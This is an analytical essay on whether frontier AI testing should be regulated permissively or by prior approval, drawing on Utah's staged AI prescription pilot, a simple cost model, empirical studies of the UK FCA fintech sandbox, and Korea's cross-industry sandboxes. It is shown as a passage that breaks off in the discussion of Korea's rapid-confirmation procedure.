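# Permissive-by-default and approval-first regulation of frontier AI testing

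## The two default rules and the forms between them

Governments regulate new technologies under one of two default rules. Under negative-list, or permissive-by-default, regulation, anything the rules do not forbid is lawful, and the regulator responds afterwards with fines or orders to stop. Under positive-list, or approval-first, regulation, only what the rules or a regulator have approved is lawful. Most countries use both, so a company can sell a new kind of chair without asking but needs a licence to sell a new medicine.

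Legislators now face this choice for frontier general-purpose AI models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier systems as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced systems". Developers test these models during training, through internal evaluation and use, with outside testers, and in limited releases. A government can allow all of this testing and intervene only if something goes wrong, or it can require permission for some or all of it.

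Schuett and colleagues address a related choice, between broad principles ("systems should be safe") and exact rules (a prescribed evaluation protocol). They recommend starting with principles under close oversight, since the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are still new. This choice is independent of the default rule, since a licence can rest on a vague principle and a negative list can consist of very exact prohibitions.

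### What happens in the absence of an answer

A law's default determines what a developer may do when no rule covers its plan or the regulator has not replied. The developer may go ahead under a permissive default and must wait under an approval-first one.

The default rule determines who bears the burden of proof. Under a permissive default, the regulator has to find a breach or gather evidence of harm, and the test runs in the meantime. Under an approval-first default, the developer has to gather evidence of safety, and the test does not happen if that evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about a new technology is nearly always inconclusive, so the default alone often determines whether a test happens.

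The default also affects who is harmed by delay. A slow regulator leaves the public exposed to a harmful test for longer under a permissive default, while under an approval-first default it harms the developer and everyone who would have gained from the product. Officials in approval regimes tend to lean towards refusal, because a wrongly approved test can end in a visible accident, while hardly anyone notices a useful test that never took place. But a developer usually knows far more about its model than the regulator does, and needing permission gives it more reason to share that knowledge.

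### From a list of prohibitions to a licence

Several forms lie between the two ends. They run here from the most permissive to the strictest.

| Form | What the developer must do | If the regulator does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| List of prohibitions | Check that no rule forbids the test | The test goes ahead |
| Duty to report | Send the regulator information, such as evaluation results or accidents | The test goes ahead |
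| Notice-and-wait | Notify the regulator and wait a fixed period | The test goes ahead when the period ends |
| Tacit approval | Apply for permission and wait for a deadline | The law treats the silence as consent |
| Regulatory sandbox | Apply for a place and accept limits on time, place or scale | The ordinary rules still block the test |
| Licence | Apply and obtain a decision | The test stays unlawful |

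Under a duty to report, the developer must inform the regulator but remains as free to test as before. Notice-and-wait also gives the regulator a chance to object before the test starts. Tacit approval, which the EU's AI Act uses for some tests in real-world conditions, works similarly, in that the developer may start if the regulator hasn't responded within a set period. But an applicant for approval has to show that it meets the conditions, and the regulator can refuse because the application is weak. Under notice-and-wait, the regulator normally needs a reason to intervene.

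Staffing matters more than one would expect from the legal label. An agency with ten reviewers and a thousand filings will allow nearly all of them under notice-and-wait or tacit approval, but delay nearly all of them under a licence.

Much of the available evidence comes from sandboxes. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the usual process, in which a firm applies for a waiver of particular obligations and the regulator weighs the likely benefits against the risk of lifting them. The firm then tests its product for a set period while the regulator watches more closely than it otherwise could. Afterwards the regulator has data on whether the waived rule was worth keeping, and in some cases it has changed the rule. The UK's financial regulator started the practice in the mid-2010s, and Korea, where much business law works by positive list, has since extended it to many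 industries.

A waiver is useful only where a rule would otherwise block an activity, so sandboxes that offer waivers are exceptions within approval-first systems and would serve no purpose in a permissive one. According to IAPP, Singapore's AI sandboxes attract firms with grants and access to AI systems instead of waivers.

### Staged approval: Utah's prescription pilot

A regulator can also grant approval in stages. Utah began such an arrangement on 5 October 2026 for a Nolla Health app that prescribes acne treatments (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Prescribing is an approval-first activity, which the law reserves for people with a licence. A state office can relax specified rules for firms that join Utah's "learning laboratory" for AI, and it did so for Nolla for twelve months.

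The app serves adults without severe acne. It works from images of the face and a questionnaire, and it can choose only from a fixed set of treatments, none of them oral. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), supervision then loosens in three steps:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
- Up to the 500th patient, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
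- From then on, a physician checks a sample every week.

The company's account, which ABC News quoted in *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), differs in some details. In it, two physicians approve each early prescription, and the final sample is 10% a month. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

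So the default for a single prescription changes after the first 100 patients. Until then, a prescription needs a physician's approval, and afterward it stands unless a physician intervenes. The app itself remains under approval throughout, because the state must sign off on each new stage.

The gates are limited in what they can detect. Nolla already reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of the app's recommendations, which is just above the 95% target. And if 500 patients pass through without a serious adverse event, that rules out only a true rate above about 0.6%, or one patient in 170, at the usual 95% confidence. That may be enough for an acne cream, but it would give almost no information about the risk of a rare and very large accident.

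Ordinary law still applies to the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla's relief to the services in its proposal. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the app's outputs, so Nolla needs prior approval and can still be sued later. Utah cannot waive federal rules either. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is an open question whether the app is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) called the state's programme controversial and noted that its three newest pilots could lead to care that no human reviews.

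### Four stages of testing a frontier model

Unlike an acne app, which stays roughly the same product from one stage to the next, a frontier model changes as its developer builds it. Who is at risk also changes, so it helps to consider the default rule separately at each stage.

During *training*, the developer uses large amounts of data and practice tasks to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer can halt a run and lose mainly time and computing power, unless somebody has stolen the weights or the model has reached systems outside its training environment. *Internal evaluation and use* comes next and overlaps with training. Staff measure what the model can do, and may also use it for the company's own code and research without the public knowing it exists. In *outside testing*, the developer gives access to chosen evaluators or customers, and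 can cut them off. *Release* opens the model to everyone. The developer can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but if people can download the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

A law can be permissive at one of these stages and approval-first at the next. For example, a statute that requires a licence before release but regulates nothing earlier is a positive list for release and a negative list for training and internal use. Developers can respond by doing more at the unregulated stages, for instance by keeping a powerful model in-house and using it heavily.

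Requiring approval before training covers more of the risk than requiring it before release, but the reviewer has worse evidence. Before training there is no model to examine, so a rule has to rely on proxies such as planned computation or the developer's security arrangements. Before release the reviewer can examine test results.

### Permissionless innovation, precaution and Collingridge's dilemma

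The best-known defence of the permissive default is *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) by Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center of George Mason University. Thierer poses "the permission question", which is whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and deploy something new. He argues that experiments should go ahead by default and that the burden of proof rests on whoever wants to stop them.

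The argument relies on opportunity cost, the benefit people give up when they choose something else. Rules barred commercial use of the internet until 1989. Thierer supposes that the people who wrote them meant well but could not imagine what an open network would bring. Nobody could see what benefits the ban had blocked until it ended. Thierer also argues that societies learn from trials, including failed ones, and that people adapt to new technologies in ways no official would have planned. Courts and existing law can deal with many of the harms that remain.

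The internet is good evidence that a prohibition can hide the benefits it prevents. It is weaker evidence about dangerous activities, because an unwanted commercial email does little damage and is easy to stop. It is also an example picked in hindsight, after the technology had turned out well.

Thierer allows exceptions. In an interview with Jared Meyer, Thierer cited a new drug as a case where serious harm could justify a restriction. The later essay *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) observes that most defenders of the idea mean something like "don't rush to regulate". The dispute is over how much evidence an exception needs. Thierer accepts a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm in one passage of the book, but asks for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm" in another. Nobody can meet the stricter test for an unprecedented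 danger until the damage is done.

The classic text for the opposite position is a January 1998 statement by 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists, whom the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) had brought together at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. They agreed that when an activity threatens health or the environment, precautionary measures should be taken "even if some cause and ...", and that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof (SEHN, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998). They objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove what hurt them. They were thinking of toxic substances and the thinning ozone layer, where damage appears late and lasts.

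Official European versions of the precautionary principle are milder. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) calls for proportionate measures that balance the freedom of firms with the reduction of risk. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's own summary, consumers and their associations must ordinarily show that a product is dangerous, unless it is a medicine, pesticide or food additive. Authorities may require a producer to prove the absence of danger in a particular case, but may not require this for all products. EPRS (2015), the European Parliament's research service, found no universally accepted definition of the principle and reported that most experts do not think it calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

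The precautionary principle is therefore different from approval-first regulation, and only the Wingspread version comes close to equating them. Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) takes the Wingspread wording as the classic formulation and applies the argument to AI as a choice between a red light and a green light, with hybrids in between. Someone could accept all of Thierer's objections to the Wingspread wording and still hold the European view.

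David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem for both approaches, which he called the dilemma of control. Croy (1996) sets it out as an argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it, but they do not know enough about its consequences to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 designers could have altered it with little effort, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone knows about these problems, but the car is hard to change because too many other things depend on it.

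The early half of the dilemma counts against prior approval, since a reviewer in 1908 would have had no useful evidence to review. The late half counts against waiting for harm, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that environmental regulation often has this problem because it tries to catch up with products already in use.

Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be found and fixed quickly and at little expense, and do little damage in the meantime. Croy objects that making decisions correctable costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without forecasting mistakes, which Collingridge thought impossible. Croy proposes only that some of the options under development be correctable. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more readily than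 they engage with the reasoning around it. This is unfortunate, because which default is better depends heavily on how easily mistakes can be corrected.

### A simple cost model

A small calculation shows why. Take one proposed test and compare a rule that requires approval with a rule that does not. The net gain from requiring approval is

**p·s·(1−r)·H − (1−p)·f·B − D**

where

- p is the chance that the test is harmful;
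- s is the share of harmful tests that review catches;
- r is the share of the harm that stopping the test afterwards would still avert;
- H is the size of the harm;
- f is the rate at which review wrongly refuses safe tests;
- B is the benefit of a safe test;
- D is the cost of delay and review.

Without prior review, a harmful test does damage of (1−r)·H, because the regulator can still stop it late and prevent the remaining r·H. Review catches a share s of such tests, and the first term is the damage this prevents. The drawbacks of review are that it wrongly refuses some safe tests and delays every applicant.

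The following values are only illustrative, and the units are arbitrary: p = 0.02, s = 0.7, H = 500, f = 0.1, B = 10 and D = 2. If the harm is completely irreversible (r = 0), review prevents 7.0 units of harm and causes 2.98 units of loss, for a net gain of about 4.0. If stopping afterwards averts 80% of the harm (r = 0.8), review prevents only 1.4 units and causes the same loss, for a net loss of about 1.6. As r rises, the gain becomes a loss near r = 0.57.

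When harm is reversible, the permissive rule becomes the better choice, because prior review has less benefit but still imposes the same delays and wrongful refusals on the safe tests, which are 98 in every 100. Prior review helps only with damage that a later order to stop would come too late to prevent.

Changing the other terms can reverse this result. If the harm is ten times larger, approval has a net gain of about 11 even at r = 0.8. If review catches only a fifth of harmful tests, as the early half of Collingridge's dilemma would suggest for a very new technology, approval has a net loss of about 1.0 even when the harm is irreversible, because it mostly adds delay.

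The value of r depends on more than the technology, because somebody has to notice the harm, somebody must have the power to stop the test, and stopping it has to work. Accident reporting and close monitoring therefore raise r and make a permissive default safer. Downloadable weights push r towards zero, whatever the regulator's powers. The model leaves out firms that never apply because approval looks too expensive, and it ignores how the lessons of one test improve a regulator's judgment of the next. Croy's objection also applies here, since nobody has reliable values of p or r for a frontier model.

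### Outcomes and how researchers measure them

Three outcomes matter for comparing the defaults in practice. *Innovation* includes investment in firms and the products they bring to market. *Accidents* are harms to users or bystanders, during a test or after it. *Regulator learning* is what a regulator finds out from supervised activity and then turns into general rules. Utah's programme aims for regulator learning, though the learning is incomplete until new rules follow. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes officials using the programme's pilots to work out where the state needs more regulation.

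Most measurement so far concerns innovation, usually using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period. Suppose firms in a sandbox raised 10 million a year before they entered and 16 million a year afterwards, while the amount raised by similar firms outside rose from 8 to 11 million. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 6 minus 3, or 3 million a year. The subtraction removes any fixed gap between the groups and the effect of anything that raised both equally, such as an industry boom. The method relies on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sandbox, which nobody can test directly.

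That assumption may not hold because of selection effects, which are differences between participants and other firms that existed before the scheme and can be mistaken for its results. Ambitious firms apply, and regulators pick promising applicants. If the chosen firms were already growing faster, they would have pulled ahead without the scheme. Researchers check for this by testing whether the two groups followed similar trends beforehand, or by comparing early entrants with firms that the regulator admitted later.

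Accidents are harder to study this way, because a scheme with a few dozen firms may have none under either good or bad rules. In the UK and Korea, firms inside and outside the sandboxes all operate in approval-first systems. Comparing them can help estimate how a supervised exception affects the firms that get one, but no statistical method can make up for the lack of a group of firms that never needed permission.

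## The UK financial sandbox and its measured effects

UK financial regulation is approval-first. A firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) before it can arrange loans, move customers' money or advise on investments. To get it, the firm must show that it has the competence and capital for the work. This is hard for fintechs, young companies that sell financial services through new technology, because investors hesitate to fund a company that has no authorisation, and without funding the company struggles to qualify.

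The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox*, a November 2015 report to the Treasury, proposed a "safe space" where businesses could test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". Applications opened in June 2016. More than 50 countries have since copied the scheme, and economists have studied the original more closely than most of the copies.

### From application to exit

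A firm applies for one of two six-month test periods a year. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the firm must offer something genuinely new that would benefit consumers, belong to or support the UK financial industry, need a sandbox test, and be ready to run one. Firms of any size can take part, and Lloyds and HSBC have both done so.

The FCA gives each successful applicant a case officer, who helps design the test and explains which rules apply. It can also waive a rule, give the firm individual guidance, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action. It has most often used restricted authorisation, under which the firm still needs approval, but only to do business on a limited scale. The firm meets requirements in proportion to its test, and in return it may not exceed the volumes in its testing plan.

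Firms that wanted to become insurers or run trading platforms mostly failed to meet the initial requirements, which for a trading platform include a large amount of capital. The FCA suggested that the insurance start-ups act as intermediaries for an established insurer instead.

Every firm must have a plan for closing its test at any point with little harm to customers. Other safeguards depend on the product. One company promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value interest-free, and the FCA made the company hold extra capital to cover those loans. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. In one test of automated financial advice, the customer got a report immediately but was told to wait for a second message before acting on it, which gave a qualified adviser time to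 check the advice.

When its test ends, the firm submits a report, leaves the sandbox and can apply for permanent authorisation. The FCA received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50, of which 41 had tested or were testing a product by October 2017. In the first round, three-quarters of the accepted firms completed their tests, and about 90% of those continued towards a wider launch. About a third of the firms that tested changed their business model significantly before continuing.

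Participating firms broadly supported the scheme in a survey that the consultancy Deloitte ran with an industry body. But they had trouble with authorisation and with finding customers to test on, and they wanted more clarity about leaving the sandbox (Deloitte's *FCA's regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018)).

### Funding, survival and patents

In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic attempt to measure what participants gain. The FCA admitted 118 of 375 applicants, in five cohorts, between November 2016 and April 2019. The economists found 106 of these firms in PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, and removed large companies and firms with incomplete records. For the remaining 56, they had the capital raised in each quarter from the start of 2014 to the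 middle of 2019.

The main comparison is between firms that had already entered the sandbox and firms that would enter later. All 56 passed the FCA's selection at some point, so the result cannot come from a general difference in quality between accepted firms and ordinary fintechs. A second comparison matches 54 of these firms with 158 fintechs that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive. Both comparisons use difference-in-differences.

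After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms still waiting to enter, or about $700,000 at the average deal. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. The matched comparison gave nearly identical figures of 15.1% and 3.3 points.

These two results are hard to reconcile. If firms raised money 50% more often and the typical deal stayed the same size, the total raised should also have risen by about 50%. The 15% comes from a regression on the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, and firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters. With so many zeros, the coefficient is not a true percentage change, and its size depends on whether amounts are measured in dollars or millions of dollars. Cornelli and colleagues also found a positive effect using models designed for data with many zeros,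 so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but the change in the probability of raising money is easier to interpret.

Firms were already raising more money in the first quarter after entering the sandbox. The difference peaked at 13% in the third quarter and disappeared after about two years. Cornelli and colleagues treat the quick increase as a sign that the sandbox itself helped firms raise money. If investors had been learning over time that these were good companies, funding should have risen gradually, whether or not the firms were in a sandbox. Early entrants had also not been pulling ahead before they entered. The evidence that the effect fades is weaker, because only the first two cohorts had entered at least two years before mid-2019.

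The results for survival and patents are weaker. By early 2022, about 75% of sandbox firms were still operating, compared with about 60% of the matched firms. But survival can't be compared before and after entry, so this only compares firms the FCA chose with firms it did not. Every sandbox firm also had to be operating when it entered, which favours the sandbox group unless the matched firms met the same condition.

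The share of quarters in which a sandbox firm obtained a patent rose from 0.8% before entry to 1.64% afterwards. At those rates, the 862 observations include only about 7 to 14 quarters with a patent. Patent offices often take years to decide, so many of the patents that firms obtained soon after entry probably came from applications filed before they entered.

### Why investors might pay more attention

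Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox works mainly by giving investors information. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an unfamiliar financial product is any good or whether it is legal, and FCA supervision gives them some reassurance about both. The case officer's advice also saves the firm money on lawyers and consultants.

If this is right, the effect should be largest where investors know least, and the data roughly fit that pattern. Most of the gain went to firms less than four years old. The effect on venture capital deals, where investors back young companies with little record, was about twice that on other deals. After entry, the average amount from each foreign investor rose by 4.3%, compared with 3.2% for each British one. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained about half as much as the others, which suggests that the case officer's advice has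 some value of its own.

Investors new to a firm also increased their funding more than existing backers did, by 4.1% compared with 2.5%. The study defines new investors as those that had put nothing into the firm before it entered the sandbox. Their funding could only go up, which makes the comparison less informative than it looks.

The result for foreign investors doesn't have this problem. The economists checked it by comparing different investors in the same firm in the same quarter, which rules out many other explanations for the gap between foreign and British investors but cannot show that the sandbox caused the overall rise in funding.

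### Selection and the regulator's endorsement

The largest doubt is about timing, because a firm chooses when to apply and the FCA admits it only if it is ready to test. A firm with a product ready for customers is likely to be looking for money anyway. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have put off raising money until the FCA accepted it. Neither would necessarily show up as rising funding before admission. Cornelli and colleagues found few differences between cohorts in age, location or revenue, but with 56 firms they could have detected only large ones.

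The regression also uses early entrants as part of the comparison for later ones. Because the effect fades, funding for the early firms is falling back just as the later firms enter, which makes the effect on the later firms look larger than it is. The second comparison mostly avoids this problem because its matched firms never entered the sandbox, so its agreement with the regression is reassuring.

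A better test would compare narrowly accepted firms with narrowly rejected ones. The FCA publishes the names of accepted firms but not of the 257 applicants it rejected, so nobody outside the regulator can run this test. Some of the rejected firms may be among the matched controls.

Even if the sandbox caused the rise, investors may have been responding more to the FCA's selection of a firm than to anything that happened during the test. Cornelli and colleagues accept that selection could work as a stamp of approval, but reply that a general stamp should help all participants, whereas small firms and firms seeking foreign money gained most. However, a stamp of approval also gives investors information, which should matter most for those same firms, so the evidence cannot separate the effect of being selected from the effect of the test.

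The FCA's endorsement is valuable partly because it is scarce, so it would lose some of its value if the FCA admitted every firm. Some of the money that endorsed firms raised might otherwise have gone to equally good firms without an endorsement, although Cornelli and colleagues think the sums were too small to matter in a UK venture capital market worth about £3.8 billion in 2016. Under a permissive default, the regulator would not select firms, so investors would have no endorsement to rely on and this part of the sandbox's benefit would not exist.

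### A second study and effects on other firms

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and came to a different conclusion. They distinguished screening, where a sandbox might pick out better firms, from momentum, where it might improve the firms it admits.

The researchers limited their sample to firms that were no more than seven years old when they entered the sandbox. They matched each with a randomly chosen firm from the same narrow industry and founding year in Beauhurst, a database of high-growth British companies. This produced 46 pairs with usable annual accounts and 38 with usable fundraising data.

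The sandbox firms were bigger than the firms they were matched with, with an average of 22 employees compared with 11. They also raised capital more often, in 17.4% of quarters compared with 12.8%. But their fundraising rate was no higher after entry. It was 19.6% before and 16.2% after, a fall too small to distinguish from chance. Hellmann and colleagues also found no improvement when they matched each firm with up to five others, or when they compared early entrants only with later ones, as Cornelli and colleagues had done. They conclude that the sandbox mainly selects stronger firms.

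| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in main samples | 56 | 46 for accounts, 38 for fundraising |
| Comparison | Later entrants; 158 matched firms | One matched firm for each |
| Sandbox firms against outsiders | 75% survived, against 60% | More staff and more frequent fundraising |
| Chance of raising capital in a quarter, after entry | Up 3.1 points | Down 1.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |
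| Other firms in the industry | Not studied | More new firms and more fundraising within a year |

The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions. With 38 pairs, the margin of error around the second study's estimate runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 6, a range that includes the first study's 3.1 points. A 50% rise from the starting rate of 19.6% would be nearly 10 points, which is outside that range. Both studies are therefore consistent with a small benefit from entry, but the second is evidence against a large one.

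Part of the gap may come from how the effect was estimated. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive. Unless the researchers centred these variables on their averages, the headline figure in such a regression applies to a firm for which they are all zero, which here would be a brand-new firm outside London run by a woman. Since young firms gained most, that figure could be well above the average effect. Hellmann and colleagues also suggest this difference in method as a possible explanation.

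The study's most original result concerns firms that never entered the sandbox. For every quarter from 2015 to 2020, it counted new high-growth companies in 23 industries and companies raising money in 18, excluding the sandbox firms themselves. When more firms from an industry joined the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in that industry two to three quarters later, and more of its companies raised money after four quarters.

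This may be because competitors can copy a new way of meeting a rule once the FCA has accepted it. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of an early crowdfunding platform, which agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms knew that the regulator would probably accept the same method from them.

The statistical support for the spillover is modest. The researchers tracked each outcome from four quarters before sandbox entry to four quarters after, producing 18 estimates. Three were positive and passed at least the loosest of the usual significance tests, but chance alone would produce about two results that extreme. One of the three also passed a much stricter test, so chance is not a very good explanation for all of them. But the FCA may have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow.

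If the spillover is real, outside firms in the same industry also gained from the sandbox. Comparing participants with them, as the other results do, would then understate what the scheme achieved.

### What the FCA learned, and what happened to customers

In the sandbox's first year, the FCA learned things it could hardly have learned from applications alone. One firm used a digital currency to send pounds to South Africa. Every transfer arrived within an hour, and the best rates were between 5% and 50% cheaper than the best alternative. But swings in the currency's value, uncertain transfer times and a shortage of exchanges limited tests of this kind. The FCA also saw banks refuse accounts to whole categories of firm, which prevented some firms from running their tests as planned. Waiving an FCA rule would not have removed this barrier, because the banks made these decisions themselves.

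The FCA said it would use these lessons in supervision and policymaking, but the 2017 report names no rule that it changed as a result. The FCA also said at the time that it was too early to draw conclusions about the sandbox's overall impact. A review it published in 2019, which Cornelli and colleagues cite, again measured the firms' success, reporting that about 80% of those that had tested successfully were still in operation.

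Less is known about harm to customers. The 2017 report gives no count of complaints, losses or compensation. The FCA says all tests kept to the standard safeguards, and one firm used its exit plan because too few people wanted the product. Even if none of the 41 tests harmed anyone, the true rate of harmful tests could be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

Neither study measured whether customers gained or lost money, whether competition lowered prices, or whether the stability of the financial system changed. Cornelli and colleagues say that the sandbox was too new to judge its effects on consumers or stability, and that they had no systematic data on firms' revenue or customers. Neither study compared the sandbox's value with its cost to the public, examined whether it helped the FCA write better rules, or included a comparison group of firms that needed no authorisation.

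### The case against extending sandboxes to AI

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, argues in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (*Georgetown Journal of International Law*, 2025) that ten years of this evidence give little support for sandboxes in AI. Allen accepts that participants benefit, but objects that the research measures little else, while the public pays for the scheme and bears the risk of weaker protection.

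Allen doubts that regulators learn much from sandboxes. Firms volunteer for them, so the regulator doesn't see firms whose products already comply with the law or firms that claim the law doesn't apply to them. Working closely with a firm may also distort the regulator's judgment. Officials want a firm to succeed after choosing it and spending months helping it, and they hear about the technology mostly from the firm itself. They may be slow to share bad news about the firm, even with other regulators.

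Some of Allen's evidence comes from outside the UK. Douglas Sarro studied Canada's sandboxes for crypto trading platforms and found that regulators kept supervising firms under the special terms long after the firms had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a new risk only when it resembled a familiar one, or after serious harm to customers had drawn public attention. A 2019 report by a United Nations office and a Cambridge research centre found that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for the report had badly underestimated the staff and money that a sandbox needs. An ordinary advice office might therefore provide much of the same benefit more cheaply.

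Sandbox tests are even harder to run across borders. When an international network of financial regulators offered joint tests in several countries, 38 firms applied, 9 passed the assessment and 2 reached live testing.

Allen argues that generative AI is too unreliable, and its uses too limited, to justify relaxing any protection. The examples date from 2024 and early 2025, and include a model that could not count the letters in "strawberry". Models have improved so much since then that this argument is now much weaker. Allen also argues that AI companies already attract enormous investment, so they don't need a scheme whose best-documented effect is to help small firms raise money. This second argument remains strong, especially for the developers of frontier models.

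Allen describes sandboxes as a rollback of protective rules, but the FCA has mostly granted restricted authorisations, under which firms must still meet conditions and accept limits on volume. In several tests, customers had safeguards designed for the product, such as the refund guarantee. The complaint about skewed learning is also weaker than it sounds, because a regulator can use a group of volunteers to find out where its rules don't fit new products, even though they are a poor basis for estimating how a whole industry behaves.

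Wolf-Georg Ringe, another law professor, argues for sandboxes, and Allen quotes him at length. Legislation on AI takes years and is hard to revise, and Ringe points out that the EU first drafted its AI Act before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. A regulator can adjust a sandbox much faster, and can find dangerous faults while few people are exposed to them. This is a reasonable argument for supervised trials, but the safety claim is no better measured than Allen's fears of harm, and it applies only to faults that show up in small trials.

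### AI Live Testing

The FCA has also started AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI applications in real conditions with help from the regulator and from Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. It complements the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, which is for firms at an earlier, experimental stage. The FCA has said it will rely on existing rules and avoid additional regulations for AI. An authorised bank therefore needs no separate AI licence before it uses a model, and AI Live Testing mainly provides it with advice and technical support.

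The proposal drew 67 responses, according to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025). Most of the industry supported it, but some respondents worried about data quality and the transparency of models from outside suppliers (A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*). Transparency is a serious concern for a bank that buys access to a frontier model, because the bank can test the model's answers but usually cannot examine how the developer trained it.

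The FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each. It began work in October 2025 with the first, which included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. In spring 2026 the FCA (2026) announced eight more participants, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. They are testing investment support for consumers, explanations of credit scores, detection of money laundering, and payments made by AI agents. The scheme covers how financial firms use models and does not supervise how developers train or release them.

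The first published product of AI Live Testing is guidance, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), issued in October 2026. It gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, its contacts with industry, and its AI schemes, including this one. The guidance is meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Prickett (2026), in *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*, reports that the FCA urged firms to concentrate on resilience and outcomes for consumers. The guidance goes further towards regulator learning than the 2017 report did, because firms outside the scheme can also use it, but it does not create a new rule.

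The FCA has not yet published results on accidents or benefits to customers. Testing in the second cohort finishes at the end of 2026, and an evaluation is due in the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation will have too few cases to estimate how often AI in finance causes harm, because there are only about 15 places.

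## Korea's sandboxes across industries, 2019 to 2026

Korea has tried to change the default for new technology across most of its economy, whereas the UK sandbox makes exceptions within one approval-first industry. Korean business law traditionally works by positive list, permitting only what is listed, so it rules out products that did not exist when legislators wrote the list. In September 2017 the government announced a move towards negative-list regulation, and in 2018 and 2019 the National Assembly passed five laws to bring it about.

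Kim and Cho (2025), in *Socio-Technical Transitions*, count 2,136 projects that the ministries had approved under the new sandboxes by August 2025, about 18 times the number of firms in the FCA's first five cohorts. Korea is therefore the main test of moving from approval-first to permissive-by-default regulation, but the move is incomplete because each firm still has to apply for its own exemption. The evidence from Korea, like that from the UK, is about relaxing approval requirements.

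### A permissive principle in approval-first laws

*韓国版規制のサンドボックスに関する現状と課題*, a Japanese-language article by the legal scholar 金 (Kim), compares the five laws. Four state the principle "permit first, regulate afterwards" for products and services that use new technology. The principle does not apply if a product would endanger people's lives or safety or, under some of the laws, seriously damage the environment. The Framework Act on Administrative Regulations, which governs how ministries make rules, goes furthest by describing a style of drafting in which a rule lists the duties and restrictions it imposes and everything else is lawful in principle. The fifth law, on finance, does not mention the principle, but 金 expects officials to apply that law in the same spirit.

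The principle guides officials when they write rules and consider applications, but it does not repeal the permit requirements in older statutes, such as those on medical devices or lodging. Korean law now states a permissive default, but the procedure remains approval-first because a firm whose product conflicts with one of those statutes still breaks the law unless a ministry exempts it.

Yun's *Care Robots* (2026), an article in the newspaper Edaily, quotes Lee Won-woo, who directs a law centre at Seoul National University, as saying that the system still effectively prohibits anything it does not explicitly permit. Lee said that only switching the whole system to a negative list would solve the problem. Critics could have said the same in 2017, before the sandboxes began.

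### Three tools for getting past a rule

Under *rapid confirmation*, a firm with a new product can begin by asking the ministry that runs the scheme which rules apply to the product. The ministry forwards the question to every agency that might have jurisdiction, and each agency has 30 days to state whether the product falls within its remit and needs a permit. The ICT, industrial and regional laws treat the product as needing no permit from any agency that doesn't reply within the 30 days.

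This is close to tacit approval and is the most permissive part of the system, which is why 金 worries about it. An agency that forgot to reply would have to let the product through, even if the technology could cause serious trouble.

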